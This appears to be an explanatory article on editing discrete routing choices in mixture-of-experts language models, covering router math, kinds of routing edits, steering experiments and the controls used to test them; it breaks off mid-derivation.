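# Editing Discrete Routing Choices Inside Neural Networks to Correct Errors

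## Discrete choices inside neural networks

Most computation inside a neural network is continuous, meaning that the numbers it works with can change by tiny amounts. Some networks also make discrete choices. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model runs only a few of its many parallel sub-networks for each piece of text. Other models replace an internal list of numbers with the closest entry in a learned dictionary, called a codebook. A routing edit changes one such choice while the network runs, at a chosen position in the text and a chosen layer, without changing the input text or the trained weights. Researchers use these edits to test whether the choice caused a mistake and whether a different choice would have corrected it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments from 2025 and 2026 on MoE language models with publicly downloadable weights.

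### From hidden states to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

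Each position in the text has its own hidden state, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts as a learned representation of the token (its embedding) and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

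$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An edit to one layer's output is therefore passed on to every later layer.

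After the last layer $L$, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, giving positive probabilities that sum to 1. The model's error is usually measured by the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0.

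### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward network in some or all of its layers with $N$ parallel ones, called experts, and runs only $k$ of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse version for language modelling and translation. The design is attractive because the number of parameters grows with $N$, while the computation per token grows only with $k$. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model used in much of this research, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them per token.

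The layer's computation takes four steps, given here in the form that Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, use. Let $x$ be the token's hidden state on entering the layer. A small learned component, the router, multiplies it by a matrix and produces one score per expert, the router logit:

$$s = W_r x + b_r$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits. This set is the token's route at that layer:

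$$S = \text{TopK}(s, k)$$

A softmax over the selected experts' logits alone gives each of them a gate weight:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

And the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x)$$

The model then adds $y$ to the residual stream. Experts outside $S$ do not run. The next MoE layer repeats this process with its own router and experts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) calls the resulting sequence of routes the token's expert path.

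Real models depart from this recipe in ways that affect an edit. Some, including *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), apply the softmax to all $N$ logits and then keep the top $k$ values without rescaling them, so the gate weights sum to less than 1. *DeepSeekMoE* also adds shared experts, which run for every token whichever experts the router selects, so changing the route doesn't change their contribution to the layer's output.

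### A layer with four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects the two with the highest router logits, which for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The layer selects experts 1 and 2. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their gate weights are $7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 \approx 0.27$, and the layer outputs $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$. (If the softmax were applied to all four logits before selection, the weights would be 0.57 and 0.21.) Expert 3 missed selection by 0.1 and expert 4 by 2.0, but neither affects the output.

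The router margin measures how close the choice was. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, defines it as the logit of the weakest selected expert minus that of the strongest unselected one, here 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the route cannot change as long as every logit moves by less than half the margin, or 0.05 in the example. The limit is half the margin because, in the worst case, expert 2's logit falls while expert 3's rises. If each moves by 0.05, they meet at 0.95, and if they move any further, expert 3 replaces expert 2.

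At that crossing point the gate weights barely move, staying at about 0.74 and 0.26. But the 0.26 weight now multiplies $E_3(x)$ instead of $E_2(x)$, so the layer's output jumps by $0.26\,(E_3(x) - E_2(x))$. The jump is tiny if the two experts compute nearly the same thing for this token, but it can be large if they don't, and its size can't be predicted from the margin.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router divides the space of possible hidden states into regions, one per route. The layer's output varies smoothly within a region and jumps at the boundaries, where the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th logits tie. The paper also proves that a randomly drifting hidden state almost surely leaves its region through a tie between one selected and one unselected expert, so a typical small disturbance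 swaps a single expert and keeps the rest. Shazeer and colleagues noted these "theoretically scary discontinuities" in 2017 but had not seen them cause trouble in practice.

A margin of 0.1 is larger than typical. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. The median was between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and the text, and 62–79% of routing decisions fell within 0.1. Close decisions are therefore normal, but these measurements don't show whether they are bad ones.

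### Codebook lookups

The other discrete variable is the code, the index of an entry in a codebook. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, take an ordinary trained model, insert lookups into its layers and train it further until it works with them in place. A lookup compares the incoming vector $a$ with every learned vector $c_i$ by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

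$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

It then throws $a$ away and passes on the most similar learned vector, or the sum of the $k$ most similar ones.

With $k = 1$ and a codebook containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the lookup maps the vector (2.5, 1) to (1, 0), because its direction is slightly closer to (1, 0) than to (1, 1). The direction of (2.4, 1) is slightly closer to (1, 1), so the lookup outputs (1, 1) instead. As with the router, a small change in the input either leaves the output unchanged or makes it jump.

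The two mechanisms do differ in what survives the choice. A selected expert still receives the full hidden state $x$, so an MoE route decides which function the layer applies to a continuous vector. A codebook lookup replaces the vector itself, and everything about $a$ beyond the choice of code is lost at that point. (Not lost to the whole model, though. Tamkin and colleagues put the lookups on the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, before these join the residual stream, so what earlier layers wrote there stays intact.)

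### What discreteness makes possible, and what it costs

A route or a code has a finite list of alternatives, whereas an ordinary hidden state does not. To edit a hidden state, an experimenter must pick a direction and a size, and if the edit fails, a slightly different one might have worked. An experimenter can also copy a route or a code exactly from one run into another, since a route in Qwen3-30B-A3B is just eight integers between 1 and 128. The MoE layer is a mixed case because its gate weights remain continuous, so an experimenter who changes the route must also choose weights for the new experts.

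The drawback of discrete choices is that they cannot be changed in small steps. Under top-$k$ selection, a router cannot move a tenth of the way from expert 2 to expert 3, and gradients give little help in choosing between the two. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss with respect to each router logit and find that, for a fixed route, it is zero for every unselected expert. Training therefore adjusts the route that ran without evaluating the alternatives. Codebooks have a similar problem. Tamkin and colleagues get around the discrete step with an approximation that sends gradients only to the chosen codes.

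A finite list can still be far too long to go through. The number of ways to choose $k$ experts out of $N$ is $\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$. For the four models that Yoon and colleagues study, it comes to:

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Possible routes per token and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (plus 2 shared) | 6 | 74,974,368 |
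| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 4,426,165,368 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1,429,702,652,400 |

Dai and colleagues used this kind of count to argue for many small experts. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows over 4.4 billion. The same growth makes it harder to search for a better route. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, computing the output of all 128 experts in a layer once is practical, but the rest of the network is nonlinear, so each combination needs its own run through the remaining layers. At a million combinations per second, testing all 1.4 trillion routes for one token at one layer would take more than 16 days. Across the model's 48 layers, the number of possible expert paths for one token is around $10^{583}$.

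Because there are so many possible routes, nobody searches them all. Any "best route" in this literature is therefore the best of those tried. Replacing only one of the eight selected experts gives 8 × 120 = 960 alternatives, which is manageable. Yoon and colleagues draw 32 alternative routes at random from among the 32 experts with the highest router logits, a pool that still contains about 10.5 million possible routes. Codebooks are easier to search. With 10,000 codes and $k = 1$, as in one of Tamkin and colleagues' small models, there are 9,999 alternatives, and a computer can try them one by one.

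### Intervening on a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to output probabilities. To intervene on it, an experimenter runs the network as usual up to a chosen layer and position, overwrites one internal value there, and continues the pass with the new value. The value may be the route, the router logits used to choose it, or a code. The experimenter then compares the output with that of an unedited run. Both runs use the same input text and weights, so any difference in the output comes from the edit.

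In the four-expert example, an intervention could force the route {1, 3}. Recomputing the gate weights from the logits 2.0 and 0.9 gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the layer now outputs $0.75\,E_1(x) + 0.25\,E_3(x)$. Athmaram and colleagues see an advantage in such edits because they change only the selection of experts, not the input each expert receives, so the experimenter can attribute the effect to the choice of experts. Strictly, this holds only at the first edited layer. After that layer the residual stream is different, so later routers receive a different vector and, with margins as thin as those Felicio measured, may well select different experts too. Attention also carries the change to later positions. The measured effect of an edit includes all these changes, unless the edit is at the last layer, which has no routers after it.

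### What counts as an error

In studies of routing edits, "error" has at least four meanings, and a result about one kind of error may not hold for the others.

Yoon and colleagues mainly define an error as a low probability for a correct token. They have a model solve mathematics problems, keep solutions that reached the right answer, and look at the probability the model assigned to each token in them. This takes little compute to measure and suits an edit that touches a single token. "Correct" is a loose term, though, because another token might also have led to the right answer. A higher probability also doesn't necessarily change the output. If an edit raises the correct token's probability from 0.20 to 0.35 while another token has a probability of 0.50, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.05 nats, but a model that always outputs its most likely token still outputs the other one.

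The same study also reports pass@K, the share of competition mathematics problems for which at least one of K attempts ends in the right answer. A wrong final answer is closer to what a user would call a mistake, but it can come much later than the routing choice that caused it, because a solution can run to thousands of tokens, each with a route at every MoE layer.

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) studies wrong judgments by models that read a worked solution up to some step and must label that step CORRECT or INCORRECT. The score is the average log-probability per token of INCORRECT minus that of CORRECT, so a positive score favours INCORRECT. Without any edit, the nine models tested had accuracies between 0.57 and 0.79, where guessing gives 0.50. An edit corrects a wrong judgment only if it moves the score across zero, so even a large change in the score can leave the judgment wrong.

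Gu instead studies errors caused by rounding. People who run large models often store internal values with fewer bits to save memory, and the resulting noise can change a close routing decision. Gu simulates 4-bit storage of the data that attention keeps from earlier tokens, and measures damage as the rise in loss over a clean run of the same model on the same text. A repair therefore aims to restore what the model would have done without the noise, and even a perfect repair would leave the clean model's own mistakes in place.

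## Ways to change a routing choice at a chosen position

Whichever kind of error an experimenter wants to correct, a routing edit has to name the choice it changes: a layer $\ell$, a token position $t$, the old route $S$, the new route $S'$, and gate weights $g'$ for the experts in $S'$. At that one place, the layer's output changes from $y$ to

$$y' = \sum_{i \in S'} g'_i \, E_i(x)$$

so the edit adds $y' - y$ to the residual stream. Everything the model has computed at lower layers and earlier positions stays as it was, including the vector $x$ entering the layer. Later layers and later positions recompute from the changed residual stream, unless the experimenter edits them as well.

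Studies that fit this definition change very different numbers of routes. Yoon and colleagues change one token's route at one layer, while Athmaram and colleagues change routes at 16 or more layers, usually for every token the model generates.

### Edits to weights and edits to the residual stream

Changing the router's matrix $W_r$ can also send a token to different experts, but it affects other tokens too. In a separate experiment, Yoon and colleagues retrain only a model's final-layer router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. The retrained router then uses the new matrix to score every token in every text. A routing edit instead applies only to the positions the experimenter picks and lasts for only one forward pass.

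Another common intervention adds a vector to the residual stream. This isn't a routing edit even when it changes the route, for a reason that Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, make exact. The router's logits are a linear function of the hidden state, so simple matrix algebra splits any hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

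The visible part determines the logits and has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. The blind part does not affect the logits. The selected experts receive both parts, so any added vector changes their input, and none changes only the selection. A vector added within the blind part changes what the experts compute but not the route, while a vector added within the visible part may also change the route.

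A blind vector can still change the route at the next layer. Across six MoE models, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a token's highest-scoring expert from either the visible or the blind part of the hidden state. The visible part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy. For the next layer's top expert, accuracy was only about 35% from the visible part, compared with 65–75% from the blind part.

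Du and colleagues compared overwriting the router logits with overwriting the whole residual vector at a single layer. Overwriting the residual vector changed the model's judgment of a solution step more in all 36 comparisons, which covered nine models and four choices of token positions. They don't conclude that routing is unimportant, because the residual vector carries far more of the computation than the logits do.

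### Replacing the set of experts

Yoon and colleagues use the most direct edit. They replace the router's top-$k$ set with another set of the same size and apply the usual softmax to the router's unchanged logits for the new set. In the four-expert example, with logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, replacing expert 2 with expert 3 gives the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 found earlier. Expert 1's weight rises only from 0.73 to 0.75, so the change in output comes almost entirely from exchanging one expert for the other.

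That isn't true of every swap. If expert 4 replaces expert 2, its logit of −1.0 gives it a weight of only 0.05, and expert 1's weight rises to 0.95. The edit mostly turns expert 1 up and expert 2 off, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence that expert 4 couldn't have helped. Yoon and colleagues limit this problem by drawing replacements only from the experts with the highest logits.

### Adding a bias to a router logit

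Instead of dictating the set, an experimenter can add a number $b$ to one expert's logit and let top-$k$ selection proceed. In the example, any bias above 0.1 brings in expert 3 at the expense of expert 2. Its gate weight is then

$$g_3 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.1 - b}}$$

A bias of 0.2 gives expert 3 a weight of 0.29, a bias of 1.1 gives it 0.50, and a bias of 8 gives it about 0.999. With a bias of 8, the layer outputs almost exactly $E_3(x)$, because expert 1 is still in the route but its weight has dropped from 0.73 to 0.001. A logit bias therefore changes both which expert runs and how much weight it gets.

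The right size for a bias depends on the model, since routers produce logits in very different ranges. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, set the bias to $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the logits. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the logit of expert 3 in the example rises from 0.9 to 1.44, which gives it a weight of 0.36. They also test a stronger version that raises an expert's logit to the highest value in the layer, plus a tiny random amount to break ties. In the example, this would give experts 1 and 3 weights of about 0.50 each. Values of $\lambda$ around 0.5 tended to work best in their experiments on non-English tasks, and they suspect that larger values disrupt the gate weights. A variant in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives a larger bias to experts that the model uses more often for the chosen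 language and that already have a large logit for the current token.

### Copying a choice from another run

An experimenter can also take the new choice from a recording. Du and colleagues record the router logits while a model processes one worked solution, the donor, and insert them while it processes another, the receiver. The model then selects and weights experts as usual, but from the donor's logits. If those logits in the four-expert layer were 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.2, the model would run experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The experts still process the receiver's own hidden state.

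Du and colleagues replace router logits at either one layer or every MoE layer. They do this for the last token of the step under judgment, its last eight tokens, eight tokens around the point where the two solutions first differ, or the whole step. After a replacement at one layer, later routers respond to the changed residual stream, but replacement at every layer prevents this at the edited positions because the donor's logits overwrite whatever the routers compute there. As a check, Du and colleagues also insert a run's own logits back into it, which should change nothing.

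Pinning copies the route itself. Gu pins routes to undo the effects of rounding, copying both the expert set and its gate weights. If the weights depend only on the logits, this gives the same mixture as copying all the logits. Copying only the set gives a different mixture, which in the example would leave expert 3 with the 0.25 that the receiver's own logits give it instead of the donor's 0.73.

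Gu also doesn't rescale the copied weights, because OLMoE-1B-7B, the study's main model, doesn't rescale its own. In the example, the original route's weights are 0.57 and 0.21. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would enlarge the routed output by 28%, which the experimenter might mistake for an effect of the route. Gu calls pinning an interchange rather than an ablation because it replaces one run's choice with another's and removes nothing. However, pinning applies experts and weights chosen for one hidden state to a slightly different one, a combination that neither run produced.

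### Switching an expert off

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) switches an expert off by lowering its logit to the lowest value in the layer. Top-$k$ selection still picks $k$ experts, so another one takes its place. In the example, switching off expert 2 lets in expert 3 with a weight of 0.25, as the direct swap did. Deleting expert 2's output without a replacement would instead leave $0.73\,E_1(x)$, or $E_1(x)$ after rescaling.

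In the same study, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn looked for experts that a model used more in languages where it answered a given factual question correctly than in languages where it failed. For each question, they then switched off up to 25 of these experts, out of about 6,000. GLM-4.5-Air lost 48% of its previously correct answers, compared with 5% when random sets of the same size were switched off. But raising these experts' logits did not improve answers in the languages where the model had failed. They suggest that the experts depend on features from earlier layers that are missing in those languages. This result is discouraging for error correction, although they describe the attempt as brief and simple.

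An expert's gate weight is a poor predictor of the effect of removing that expert. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compared removing a heavily weighted expert with removing a lightly weighted one for the same token. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the difference in loss remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests at only one of five layers, the last.

### Selection and weight change together

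Six of the operations above lead to the same route in the four-expert layer, but not to the same output:

| Operation | Route | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | {1, 2} | 0.73 | not selected |
| Swap expert 2 for expert 3 | {1, 3} | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Switch expert 2 off | {1, 3} | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Add half a standard deviation to expert 3's logit | {1, 3} | 0.64 | 0.36 |
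| Raise expert 3's logit to the maximum | {1, 3} | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Insert the donor's logits | {1, 3} | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Add 8 to expert 3's logit | {1, 3} | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If the last edit corrected an error, the cause might be that expert 3 ran, that it dominated the output, or that expert 1 contributed almost nothing.

Changing the selected experts' weights can affect the loss even when the route stays the same. In *Beyond Routing*, Li (2026) kept the eight selected experts in OLMoE-1B-7B and their total weight fixed, and changed only how they shared that weight. Li tried 20 ways of dividing it, including giving all of it to a single expert. Picking the best division for each token, with knowledge of the text that followed, lowered the loss by only 0.016 nats on average. In one test, a single division chosen on separate data and applied to every token did not lower the loss. In another,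 weighting all eight experts equally lowered it by 0.014 nats. When a single expert received all the weight, the router's top-scoring expert was the best choice in only 17.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### Steering a colon onto another path

Athmaram and colleagues faced this confound in their study of logit biases, and they went further than the others in trying to separate the two effects. They started from Ye and colleagues' finding that a colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B takes visibly different expert paths depending on whether it introduces a type annotation in Python code, introduces a list or explanation, or separates hours from minutes. Athmaram and colleagues asked what happens if a colon with one use has to follow the path of a colon with another.

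They build a target path from a handful of example tokens with the use or meaning they want. They run each example through the model, note its highest-scoring expert at every layer, and take the most common one at each layer as the target. For layer $\ell$ and a set of examples $W$, that is

$$j^*_\ell = \arg\max_j \left|\{w \in W : \text{expert } j \text{ has the highest logit for } w\}\right|$$

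During generation, one method adds 8 to the target expert's logit at each steered layer, by default layers 16 to 31 of the model's 48. The router still selects the other seven experts. A random-path comparison adds the same bias to one randomly drawn expert per layer.

For the colon, Athmaram and colleagues steered layers 8 to 39. After a type-annotation colon, the unedited model continued with Python types such as `List[int]`. When steered onto the clock-time path, the model produced strings like `188108824081`. The share of digits in the text rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for a random path. They report this as a 44-fold increase over random, but part of that ratio comes from random paths suppressing digits. Compared with the unedited model, the increase is about ninefold. Steering from any of the three uses to any other made the target use's typical tokens 2 to 40 times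 as probable as under a random path.

The edit clearly controls the output. But the original continuations were sensible code, while the new ones are not code and mostly aren't plausible times either. This is evidence that routes affect the text, but not that changing them can repair it.

### Religion and money shift probabilities but not the text

Paths for topics behaved differently. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Since Chinese and English words share no tokens, the path could not work by repeating its own examples. It made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as a random path did, and 12.4 times as likely on a second list of words not used to build the path. The religion path also outperformed each of 30 random paths. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely as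 a random path did, but did not do so on its second list.

The probability of a religion word rose from 0.12% to only 0.83%. The generated text hardly changed. Under the money path, the share of money words stayed near 1%, no higher than under a random path.

Athmaram and colleagues suspect that a digit in the text makes another digit more likely. To test this, they steered only some of 12 generated tokens. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21. Steering the first four raised it to 0.60, compared with 0.79 for all twelve. If steering affected only the tokens it was applied to, the share would be about 0.39 even if all four were digits, so the later tokens must also have contained more digits than usual. Steering that began after the fourth token still raised the share to 0.41.

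This is good evidence about digits. The other half of the explanation, that religion and money words don't reinforce themselves, is still a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that there is usually nothing to reinforce, since at 0.83% per token, a 20-token continuation has only about a 15% chance of containing any religion word. The same bias gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.457.

### Expert identity and gate weight

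Raising the bias from 6 to 8 increased the clock-time probability from 0.139 to 0.457, even though the target expert already had the highest logit at every steered layer with a bias of 6. Since the target was in the route at both strengths, the extra effect most likely came from its gate weight. The bias of 8 pushed that weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that the router itself ranks first.

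Athmaram and colleagues therefore dropped the bias and forced either the religion expert or a random expert into the route at a range of set weights. As the religion expert's weight increased, the probability of religion words rose from 0.0025 to 0.014, compared with 0.0029 in the unedited model. The random expert never raised it above the unedited level. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert raised the probability to 3.45 times the unedited level (95% interval 1.44 to 9.82). At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, it did not raise the probability (0.95 times the unedited level).

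Those are the weights before the model rescales all eight to sum to 1. After rescaling, they were 0.55 and 0.27. The test at a "natural" weight therefore still gave the expert more than a natural weight, and the null result came at about twice an equal share (1/8). On the second word list, the effect at 0.42 was 2.91 times, but its interval included 1 (no effect).

Two further comparisons tested whether other prominent experts would have the same effect. One used experts that the router selects about as often as the religion experts, and the other used experts whose output vectors are about as long. Length matters because a selected expert may still output something close to zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They measure an expert's contribution as its gate weight times the length of its output, $g_i \|E_i(x)\|$. With the full bias, the religion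 path raised religion words to 3.7 times the level reached with the frequency-matched experts and 6.6 times the level reached with the length-matched ones. On the second list, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5. The identity of the expert therefore seems to matter, but mostly at weights the router would rarely give it.

### Where steering works and what it leaks into

Steering worked in the middle of the network. For clock times, steering the middle layers gave a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 for early layers and 0.088 for late ones. For religion, steering had an effect only in the two middle windows of eight layers.

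It also worked for only a few of the nine topics tested. Religion steered most strongly (20 times the random path in this comparison), then money (6.3 times). Law steered weakly, with no effect on its second word list, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not steer reliably. Athmaram and colleagues couldn't explain the ranking. They had predicted that religion and astronomy would have more distinctive word vectors than two deliberately generic topics, but the generic topics had the more distinctive vectors. Word frequency didn't predict the ranking either.

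Some paths raised the log-odds of the wrong words. The religion and money paths each raised their own words most, by 2.59 and 1.16. But the nature path raised religion words by 1.67 and lowered nature words by 0.40, and the law path raised religion words slightly more than law words. Overlap between the paths didn't account for this. Using the nature path to correct an error about nature would have pushed the model towards religion.

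### Weaker results on other models

The religion path did less in three other models:

| Model | Topics with their own path, of six | Religion words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1× |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 3 | 3.2× |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 | 1.3× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2× |

Athmaram and colleagues propose that a topic can be steered only if it has its own path. The table gives little support for this, since steering barely works in OLMoE, which has a separate path for every topic, and works better in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has only three separate paths.

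Part of OLMoE's weak result comes from its gate weights. The model doesn't rescale them, so its selected experts normally have a total weight of about 0.4. A bias of 8 raises that total to about 0.98, so the edit more than doubles the weight on the routed experts' output as well as changing its content. With the plain bias, the clock-time path left OLMoE's digit share at 0.04. When Athmaram and colleagues scaled the weights back to their normal total, the share rose to 0.28, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Religion words remained at or below the unedited level.

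All these experiments force a token to use a particular expert. Athmaram and colleagues also removed a single target expert at one layer when the router had selected it without intervention, and compared this with removing a matched expert. On 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per topic, removing the target expert did not reliably hurt predictions of religion words or clock times more than removing the matched expert did. The test had little chance of detecting a difference for clock times, because the unedited model already gave the right tokens a probability of 99.98%. They did not remove a whole path.

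## Random baselines and matched controls

An edit can often correct a wrong output without supplying anything the model lacked. In the task that Du and colleagues use, a model can answer only CORRECT or INCORRECT, so anything that flips a wrong judgment also corrects it, and random noise sometimes does this. When they added noise to the router logits at every MoE layer, in amounts matched to their real edits, 3–11% of judgments flipped, depending on the model. Someone who tried enough random edits on one wrong judgment could well find one that corrected it.

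Harmless edits can mislead in the same way. *From Observation to Intervention* removed up to seven of a token's eight selected experts at a single layer of OLMoE-1B-7B. Removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats at the layers tested among the first ten, and by 0.43 nats at the last layer. In those earlier layers, any rule for finding dispensable experts will look successful, including random selection.

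A control is a second edit that resembles the original edit but lacks the feature thought to matter. If the control works just as well, that feature wasn't responsible.

### Six controls

| Control | What it keeps the same | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No-op patch | Every value, because the run gets its own activations back | The patching code changes the output by itself |
| Random expert | Layer, position and number of experts changed | Any other expert would have done |
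| Random edit of equal size | Place of the edit and length of the change it makes | Any disturbance that large would have done |
| Equal number of edits at random positions | Kind and number of edits | It makes no difference where the edits go |
| Matched donor from another problem | The donor's label and, where possible, the type and position of its error | Any donor of that kind would have done |
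| Same-label placebo | The correctness of two donors whose wording differs | Wording produces the effect |

The controls are ordered only roughly by strictness, because random positions test where an edit is made, while the other controls test what it inserts.

A no-op patch tests the software. When Du and colleagues ran this check, no judgment flipped in any of the nine models. However, when they scored the same unedited inputs in a separate set of runs, four models gave slightly different scores, for reasons they did not find. Accuracy changed by at most 0.006, but some effects in this literature are not much larger, so it helps to compare edits within a single run.

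Comparing a chosen expert with a random one tests whether the choice matters, as Athmaram and colleagues did with random expert paths. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) applied the same test to sets of experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. For each of three languages and three broad abilities, they switched off the 16 of 128 experts that the router most favoured for that kind of text, and compared the damage with that from switching off 16 random experts. Switching off the Arabic set raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, above the threshold of 0.64 nats, which was two standard deviations above the mean of about ten random draws.

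Five of the six sets beat their thresholds. But Salomone and colleagues also required that no other language or ability suffer more than a third as much as the intended one, and only the Arabic set met this condition once they allowed for sampling error. The Chinese set, for example, raised the loss by 0.63 nats on Chinese and 0.37 on English. Beating random experts therefore shows that the chosen experts matter, but not necessarily for the reason the experimenter has in mind.

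A random edit of equal size replaces the vector an edit adds with a random vector of the same length. This is a fair test of whether the vector's direction matters, but a weak test of whether it matters for the right reason. A network's real activations have structure that random vectors lack, so even an activation copied from an irrelevant text may well disturb the model more than noise does.

Random positions are useful when the claim is about location, and Gu uses them as a baseline for choosing which tokens to repair. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a clear example in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small two-layer networks to close nested brackets, so they knew exactly which earlier bracket the model had to look up. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0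 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen link.

The last two controls in the table need donors, and they are the ones that most edits in the literature have never faced.

### One expert under several controls

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied several of these controls to the same expert, without changing any routes. They took prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and added noise to the subject's token embeddings, which weakened the model's preference for the true answer (Virginia) over a false one (Milan). They then restored parts of the noise-free run at the last token and measured how far the logit gap between the two answers recovered. They chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested them on another 128.

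In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of layer 44 widened the gap by 0.901. Restoring only the contribution of expert 69 widened it by 0.463, about half as much. The controls then went as follows:

| Comparison for expert 69 | Result |
|---|---|
| Advantage over the other experts selected at that layer | 0.400 |
| Advantage over an expert with a similar gate weight | 0.459 |
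| The same advantage after scaling both contributions to equal length | 0.188 |
| Effect of expert 69's contribution taken from a different fact | −0.032 |

Much, but not all, of the expert's advantage over its neighbours came from the length of its output. The last row is the most convincing because the patch comes from the same expert in the same layer, yet fails when it concerns the wrong fact. The expert's contribution is therefore specific to the fact in the prompt. Even so, the true answer never became the model's most likely next token.

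The result did not carry over to Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts. There, the chosen expert did worse than the other selected one by 0.175, but the selected pair beat randomly drawn pairs by 0.303. An experimenter who tested only single experts would have wrongly concluded that the choice of experts didn't matter.

### Splitting a change of route from a change of content

Lu and colleagues restored what an expert had computed, which depends on both the hidden state it received and the router's choice. A routing edit changes only the router's choice. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) compares two runs of the same model on the same question, one with a worked example in the prompt and one without, to find out how much of the change in an MoE layer's output comes from the hidden state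 and how much from the router's choice.

For a given token and layer, let $x$ and $g$ be the hidden state and gate weights without the worked example, and $x'$ and $g'$ those with it. Unselected experts have a gate weight of zero, so the sums can run over all experts. The layer's output changes by

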